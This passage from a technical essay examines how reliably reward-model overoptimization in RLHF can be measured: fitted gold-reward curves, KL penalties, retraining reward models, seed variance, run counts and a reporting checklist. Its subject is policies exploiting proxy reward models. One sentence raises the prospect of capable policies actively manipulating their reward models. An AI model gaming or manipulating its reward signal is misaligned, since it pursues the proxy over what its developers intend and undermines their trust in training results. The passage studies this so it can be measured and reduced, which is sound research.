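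Other experiments give conflicting results on policy size, but none is a clean test. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier under judges that reason before answering. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training, at about 460 steps. With a judge that answers immediately, the two larger policies peaked at steps 450 and 420, respectively. These are single runs, and steps can't substitute for KL, since the larger policy in the 2022 study moved less far per step than the smaller one.

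In the direct-alignment experiments, 1-billion-parameter policies overoptimized almost immediately, and 6.9-billion-parameter policies were less prone to it. Direct-alignment methods have no separate reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. The result may be another case of larger reward models being more robust.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards varied output instead of penalizing distance from the initial policy. At similar KL values, its 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no immediate collapse. Size alone seems unlikely to explain why the middle model did worst. The training was also very sensitive to the learning rate, so tuning or chance may explain the collapse better than size does.

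Whether policy size affects overoptimization is therefore still open. The 2022 comparison is evidence against a large effect in one set-up, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

### A KL penalty acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty strengths, and found that gold reward depended only on the KL reached. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalized run, so they can't have been the same policies stopped earlier. The KL penalty is therefore equivalent to early stopping only in its effect on gold reward.

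The curves for several penalties overlapped, which is better evidence than a comparison of two runs. But a strong penalty stops a policy at a small d, where even substantially different coefficients give similar gold rewards. In the invented example, a 10% difference in β changes gold reward by 0.1 at d = 3 and by 0.7 at d = 10. Curves that overlap at low KL therefore don't rule out a difference in β. At high KL, a modest effect of the penalty would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the seed.

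Raychev and colleagues also tried KL penalties from 0.1 down to 0.002. The peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 as the penalty weakened, although not with every reduction. We would expect this pattern if the penalty acted like early stopping and all the runs were still short of their peak. But the result doesn't test whether the penalty acts this way, because the smoothed KL values are too unreliable for comparing policies at equal KL distances.

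So the claim is plausible for the settings in the 2022 study, but given that study's warning about hyperparameters, it shouldn't be treated as a general rule. Other fits also depend on this claim. The direct-alignment study fits one curve to policies trained with seven penalty strengths, which makes sense only if the penalty affects quality mainly through d.

### Fresh reward models add βd log k

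The formula for splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, comes from a short calculation. If every round covers d/k and has the same α and β, the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining, which arises because each round returns to the steep early part of the curve. With d = 10 and β = 0.30, two rounds add 2.1 to the gold reward. A hundred rounds would add 13.8, more than four times the highest gold reward that one run can reach, so the formula must eventually fail. Gao and colleagues say that it can only hold up to some maximum k.

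The assumption that the coefficients stay constant between rounds is a much bigger problem here than noise in β. A 10% error in β changes the predicted benefit by 10%, or 0.2 for two rounds. But if α falls from 1.0 in the first round to 0.7 in the second, the benefit of two rounds shrinks from 2.1 to 0.6.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* provides evidence against constant coefficients. It describes four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy, with new comparisons collected from the latest policy before each round. When every round restarted from the initial policy, later reward models produced higher gold reward at the same KL, though the improvement diminished after about three rounds. With constant coefficients, every restarted policy would have followed the same curve. Accumulating comparisons explains part of the improvement, but reward models trained on only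 the newest comparisons also produced better curves than the first round.

The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the worst-performing approach in these experiments. The average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The paper attributes this partly to the policy's output becoming less varied, which left less room for improvement in later rounds. But each round lasted 6,000 PPO steps, long enough for overoptimization, and the formula's benefit comes from stopping rounds early. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from many short rounds.

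The eight-seed results are fairly strong evidence that retraining reward models helps. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the assumption behind βd log k failed when tested.

### How much precision does each use need?

How much noise is tolerable depends on how the coefficients will be used. The table gives the largest acceptable between-run spread in β for several uses, calculated with an average β of 0.30, normally distributed variation and a constant α of 1.0. The limits for the budgets and the extrapolation are also calculated as if the developer knew the average β exactly, so a real application would need an even smaller spread.

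| Purpose | Required reliability | Largest acceptable spread in β |
|---|---|---|
| Show that gold reward rises and falls | True of 98% of runs | 50% |
| Rank two proxies whose β differs by 0.15, one run each | Correct 95% of the time | 21% |
| Rank two proxies whose β differs by 0.03, one run each | Correct 95% of the time | 4% |
| Predict the next run's peak KL within a factor of four | Correct 95% of the time | 10% |
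| Predict the next run's peak KL within a factor of two | Correct 95% of the time | 5% |
| Predict gold reward at d = 20 within 0.5 | Correct 95% of the time | 1.4% |

A direct measurement of σ_b would help most with ranking. The seed may affect β about as much as reward-model size does, as is sometimes said, and the differences among the five 44-million-parameter proxies suggest this. But it is an inference, because none of these studies measured both effects on β in the same set-up. The data to compare them may already exist, since the eight-seed study recorded gold reward and KL for individual seeds and used proxies of two sizes. The comparison would require fitting α and β to each run.

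Ranking proxies by their validation loss would take less compute, because it requires no policy training. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data, but found only weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues found evidence against relying on accuracy alone. One of their judges agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time partway through its training and 82.3% later, yet the earlier version trained better policies.

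Imprecise coefficients matter less when setting a KL budget, because the gold-reward curve is flat near its peak. Stopping early also loses less gold reward than overshooting by the same factor, so a developer can still set a useful budget by staying well below the predicted peak. Copying a budget from another project is riskier. In the maximum-entropy experiments, the same KL was harmless for one model but coincided with severe overoptimization in another, while training with an ordinary KL penalty stayed stable at 6.9 billion parameters and used only a small KL budget.

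Extrapolation needs the most precise coefficients. With a 10% spread in β, the predicted gold reward at d = 20 is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so a developer couldn't be confident that the policy would still be better than it was before training. Extending the trend in β to larger reward models adds the risk that the trend's assumed shape is wrong. If β fell in a straight line against the logarithm of parameter count, from 0.40 at 3 million parameters to 0.20 at 3 billion, it would reach zero at 3 trillion, where the formula predicts no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues also advise caution about extrapolation, because more capable policies might actively manipulate their reward models, which the policies in their experiments were too weak to do.

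## How many runs does a usable coefficient need, and what should be reported?

If β varies by 10% between runs, about seven runs are enough to locate a recipe's typical peak KL within a factor of two. Three runs are enough to show that gold reward declines, but little else. Both numbers come from ordinary small-sample calculations and depend heavily on the spread between runs.

### The arithmetic of small samples

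A 95% interval for the average of k runs extends ts/√k to either side, where s is the standard deviation among the runs and t is the multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives this half-width in units of s. The last column gives the true difference between two groups, such as runs against two different proxies, that a two-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time, measured in between-run standard deviations.

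| Runs in each group | 95% half-width of one average | Detectable difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The third run narrows the interval the most, to less than a third of its width with two runs. Going from three runs to five halves it, and after that each doubling of the number of runs narrows it by about a third. In the invented example, where β is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a comparison would reliably detect a difference in β as small as 0.09 (31%) with three runs per proxy, or 0.04 with ten.

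The number of runs needed to locate the peak depends on the spread in β and the precision required. These figures again fix α at 1.0 and assume an average β of 0.30. They show how many runs keep the 95% interval for the recipe's typical peak KL within the stated factor, if the sample standard deviation equals the true one.

| Spread in β between runs | Within a factor of 4 | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 1.5 |
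|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 20% | 8 | 20 | 50 |

All of this assumes that β varies smoothly around an average. Detecting rare collapses takes far more runs. If one run in ten collapses, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### What reinforcement learning researchers recommend

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend choosing the number of seeds by power analysis, which means running a small pilot to estimate the spread, then calculating how many runs would detect the difference you care about. On HalfCheetah, they compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. With five seeds each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five seeds would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and ten seeds 19% of the time. With ten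 seeds each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

Those percentages are for a one-sided test, which assumes you know in advance which version should win. For a two-sided test, they would be about 63% and 30%.

A small pilot tends to underestimate the standard deviation, and therefore the number of runs needed. In an example from Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs per group, but someone whose five-run pilot underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would plan only seven. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, followed by more runs than the calculation gives.

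The Greek fine-tuning study had a smaller pilot of three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. From this, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to detect their largest effect (6.3 points) with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They could not run that many seeds for either. But three runs leave the standard deviation so uncertain (2.3 to 27.7 points) that the same formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds for the larger effect. A three-run pilot can therefore show that noise is a problem, but it is too small to determine how many seeds the full experiment needs.

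Colas and colleagues also compared DDPG with itself, using two sets of five seeds, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031) and a bootstrap interval that excluded zero. When they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm at random, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time with five runs per group, twice the intended rate. The t-test did better, and they advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which bootstrap intervals also needed about 20 runs to be accurate.

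Few groups can train 20 policies per setting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) accept that most will train 3 to 10 and study how to make the best use of them. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then sampled smaller sets of those runs. It took 50 to 100 runs for the uncertainty in the usual summary, the median score across games, to become small. They recommend reporting intervals and pooling information across games. A stratified bootstrap resamples the runs of each game separately and recomputes the overall score each time, so five runs on 26 games supply 130 scores. With three runs per game, the intervals were still too narrow.

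An overoptimization study usually has one task, so it can't pool across games, but it often has several proxies. If the spread in β is similar for all of them, the runs can share one estimate of it. Take seven proxy sizes with two runs each. Analysed alone, one size has an interval of ±9.0 standard deviations around its average β. With a spread estimated from all seven pairs, the multiplier comes from a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, and the interval shrinks to ±1.7. That takes 14 runs, and it gives a far better trend than 14 runs at one size. (If the spread grows in proportion to β, the analyst should pool the spread of log β instead.)

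The accuracy effect in the Greek study survived for a similar reason. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 6.9 points (p = 0.0008) from 15 separately trained models. A difference that large between two single runs would have been within the range that the seed alone produced.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and is steadier than the median. It's a poor choice for β, though, because it could leave out the runs that collapsed. Their other recommendation, plotting the whole distribution of scores, suits overoptimization better.

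### Should the extra runs go to the reward model or the policy?

A new run can repeat policy training alone or start by retraining the reward model. Suppose β has a standard deviation of σ_R between reward models trained with different seeds, and a further σ_P between policy runs against the same reward model. With r reward models and p policy runs against each, the variance of the average β is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\beta) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{rp}.$$

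More policy runs per reward model shrink only the second term. With illustrative values of σ_R = 0.03 and σ_P = 0.02, the ways of allocating six policy runs compare as follows.

| Reward models | Policy runs against each | Standard error of average β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.015 |

With the first design, the analyst would also underestimate the error. The six β values would typically have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the analyst would report a standard error of about 0.008. The true standard error is nearly four times as large, so the reported 95% interval would contain the recipe's average β less than half the time.

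Training six reward models takes more compute than training one, but each usually takes much less than a PPO run. With these standard deviations, adding a second policy run per reward model is a better use of compute than training more reward models only if training a reward model takes more than 4.5 times as much compute as a policy run.

There are two reasons to use more than one policy run per reward model. First, a developer who has already chosen a reward model and wants to know how policies will behave against it should use all six runs on that model, because σ_R is then irrelevant. Second, σ_R and σ_P can't be separated with only one run per reward model, so an experiment meant to find out which stage causes the variation needs at least two policy runs against several of the reward models.

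Researchers can add the initial policy to the same scheme as a third stage. If every run starts from the same fine-tuned model, the results apply only to that starting point.

### Fitting the curves

Before training, the analyst chooses the formula, the KL estimator, the range of d and the number of runs. The analyst then trains every run well past the expected peak and measures each one at the same values of d, for example at 1, 2, ..., 10, so that the fits are comparable.

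The next step is to fit each run separately by least squares with both coefficients free, which gives one pair (α, β) per run. A table of these pairs is the most useful thing a paper can publish, because readers can calculate almost every other quantity from it. If the study also needs fits with α held constant, those can go in a second table.

The table should still include runs with a fitted β of zero or less, which means that the curve has no peak, and collapsed runs, whose β may be twice as large as in the others. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers who study rats in mazes commonly exclude animals that perform badly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping a run.

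To get intervals, treat the pairs as the data. With fewer than about 20 runs, the t-distribution is safer than the bootstrap. With more, a bootstrap should resample whole runs, because resampling checkpoints would be pseudoreplication. If several policies share a reward model, the bootstrap should draw reward models and keep each one's policy runs together. The equivalent mixed-effects model for policy run p against reward model r is

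$$R_{rpj} = (\alpha + a_r + a_{rp})\,d_j - (\beta + b_r + b_{rp})\,d_j\log d_j + \varepsilon_{rpj},$$

where a_r and b_r are the reward model's departures from the average coefficients, a_rp and b_rp are the policy run's further departures, and j numbers the checkpoints.

Because errors in α and β are correlated, the paper should report a joint 95% confidence ellipse for their averages. If the coefficients are normally distributed, Hotelling's standard formula gives an ellipse that extends 16 standard deviations to either side of each average with three runs, 2.3 with five and 1.0 with ten. With two runs, the formula gives no ellipse. Claims about both coefficients at once therefore need at least five runs.

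The KL distance at the peak, KL*, needs its own confidence interval. Each run gives one value of log KL*, so even three runs give a finite interval. The analyst computes a t-interval for the mean of log KL* and converts the endpoints back to nats. Readers setting a KL budget also need the wider prediction interval for the next run.

### Testing the fit on new data

A fit should also predict data left out of it, and the natural choice is to leave out the high-KL end of each run. On the invented curve, with independent noise of 0.1, a fit to d = 1, 2, ..., 7 predicts the gold reward measured at d = 10 with a typical error of about 0.2. Errors of 0.5 in the same direction in most runs would mean that the formula has the wrong shape.

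*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses this test throughout. In its three repeated runs, the fit to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the reward up to 16,000. The paper also varied where the fit begins. For its largest run, a power law fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a final success rate of 1.0, while the same law fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours predicted 0.74. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 from both starting points, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

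The same check works for α and β. Fitting the best-of-n formula to noiseless points from the invented PPO curve puts the predicted peak at a KL of 28 nats when the measurements stop at d = 5 and at 65 nats when they stop at d = 10. The correct formula gives 106 nats in both cases. A predicted peak that moves outwards as the data extend is a sign that the formula is wrong, even if R² is high.

Holding out the end of a run tests the shape of that run's curve. To test whether the coefficients describe the training recipe, the analyst can hold out one whole run at a time and predict its curve from the others.

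The last step is to repeat a few runs in a second codebase, since adding seeds in one codebase can't reveal a shift caused by the code. The table of detectable differences applies here too. If the spread is 10%, three runs in each codebase would reliably reveal a 31% shift in β but could easily miss a 15% shift, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out a moderate dependence on the code.

### Implausibly narrow intervals in the Chinchilla scaling law

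An interval can be badly wrong even when it is based on hundreds of runs. The Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann et al., 2022) predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of training text. It can also be used to calculate the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with computing power. One of the paper's three methods gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent.

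Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 training runs from a plot published by Hoffmann and colleagues. They refitted the scaling law to these runs, then to each of 4,000 resamples of whole runs. Their estimate was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so their 80% interval was about 50 times as wide as the published one. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the published precision would have required about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably trained fewer than 500.

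The cause was that the original code averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimizer stop too early. It also stopped early in every bootstrap refit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the refits agreed almost perfectly. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked the correction with 115 points recovered from another plot and also got an interval more than 40 times wider than the original. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't search many starting points in their bootstrap either, but their optimizer got very close to the minimum. The interval therefore seems to come out too narrow when refits start from the finished fit and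 the optimizer also stops early.

Both formulas for gold reward avoid this problem, because least squares gives α and β directly. The problem could come back with the three-constant version, d(α − βd^γ), or with any other formula that has to be fitted by a search. A search can also settle on one of many nearly equivalent answers. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed data on which two fits both had errors within 1% of the minimum, but their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss at much larger scale differed by a factor of 75. They recommend reporting the range of predictions from all the near-best fits. That range comes from one fixed set of runs, so variation between runs has to be added to it.

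Rounding caused a separate error in the Chinchilla paper, which printed a fitted exponent of 0.2849 as 0.28. For a typical dataset, that difference inflates the part of the loss due to limited data by about 13%. Overoptimization coefficients are just as sensitive to rounding. With α = 1.0, a β printed as 0.30 could be anything from 0.295 to 0.305, which puts the peak anywhere from 95 to 119 nats.

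The correction lowered the implied ratio from about 70 training tokens per parameter to about 20, in line with the original study's other two methods. The main conclusion, that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, did not change. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) acknowledges that the same criticism may apply to its own fits, which rest on 47 experiments.

### What if repeated runs cost too much?

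The usual objection to repeating runs is that it takes too much compute, and this is a valid objection for the largest runs. The largest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* took 100,000 GPU-hours, and it would be unreasonable to expect ten such runs for an error bar.

The same paper shows a cheaper way, which is to apply the 0.02 margin on the fitted ceiling from its three repeated runs to its other comparisons. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the two extra runs took about 32,000, less than 8% of the project's total of more than 400,000. It gave no general margin for the slope, B, because the margin may differ between algorithms. (That caution also applies to β, which describes the shape of a curve more than its height.)

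The borrowed margin of 0.02 is too small for comparing single runs. If the three ceilings were spread evenly over the reported ±0.015, their standard deviation was 0.015, and two single runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.02 about a third of the time. A much larger difference, such as the 0.09 gained from higher numerical precision, still looks large enough to detect with a single run of each kind.

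One run is also enough for claims about that run, such as which checkpoint was best. If the claim is only about the overall trend, one run per setting is defensible in a sweep over many reward-model sizes.

When repeating runs on a large model isn't feasible, they can be repeated on a smaller one. The study of repeated rounds of RLHF used eight seeds per method with a 410-million-parameter policy, so seven to ten runs are realistic at that scale. These runs give a rough estimate of the spread in β, show whether α and β vary together, and reveal large effects of implementation details. Applying the spread to a model a hundred times larger assumes that it doesn't change with size. The rate of collapse is especially risky to carry over, since Huang and colleagues saw collapses only at their smallest model size.

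Best-of-n experiments can measure the effect of the reward model's seed with little compute. Every proxy can score the same pool of responses, which has to be generated and scored by the gold model only once. Testing ten proxies therefore takes far less than ten times the compute of testing one, and the spread in their best-of-n coefficients shows how much retraining the proxy matters. But best-of-n leaves out policy training, and the proxies that Coste and colleagues tested produced much more spread under PPO. A small spread in best-of-n is therefore only weak evidence that the seed matters little under PPO, though a large spread is a reason to distrust a coefficient from a single proxy.

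Sharing checkpoints between runs saves less compute than it appears to. If a developer trains one policy halfway and then continues it six times with different seeds, the total compute is that of 3.5 full runs instead of 6. But if the β values of the six branches have a correlation of 0.5 because of their common first half, their average is only as precise as that of 1.7 independent runs. The same compute would have been enough for three independent runs. Branching gives a more precise average for the same compute only if the correlation is below about 0.14, so the first half of training would need to have little influence on β. Sharing only an initial policy is less of a problem, because developers often keep that model fixed anyway.

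If money allows for only three runs, publishing the three pairs of coefficients with a wide interval is better than averaging the curves and fitting once, because another group can add its own runs to the published pairs.

### A reporting checklist

- How many independent runs stand behind each coefficient, and which stages each run repeated: the initial policy, the reward model, policy training.
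- α and β for every run, fitted with α free and printed to at least three significant figures, including runs that collapsed or never peaked.
- The joint region for the average α and β, the interval for the peak KL, and the method behind each. A proposed KL budget also needs the prediction interval for a new run.
- The formula, the range of d, the KL estimator and its units, and the zero point and scale of the gold reward.
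- The prediction error on the held-out high-KL end, and on held-out runs if there are enough of them.
- The code version, the learning rate, and the settings for whitening, advantage normalization and clipping, with the coefficients from a second implementation where one exists.
- Any exclusions, how many comparisons the authors made, and whether they fixed the number of runs before seeing the results.
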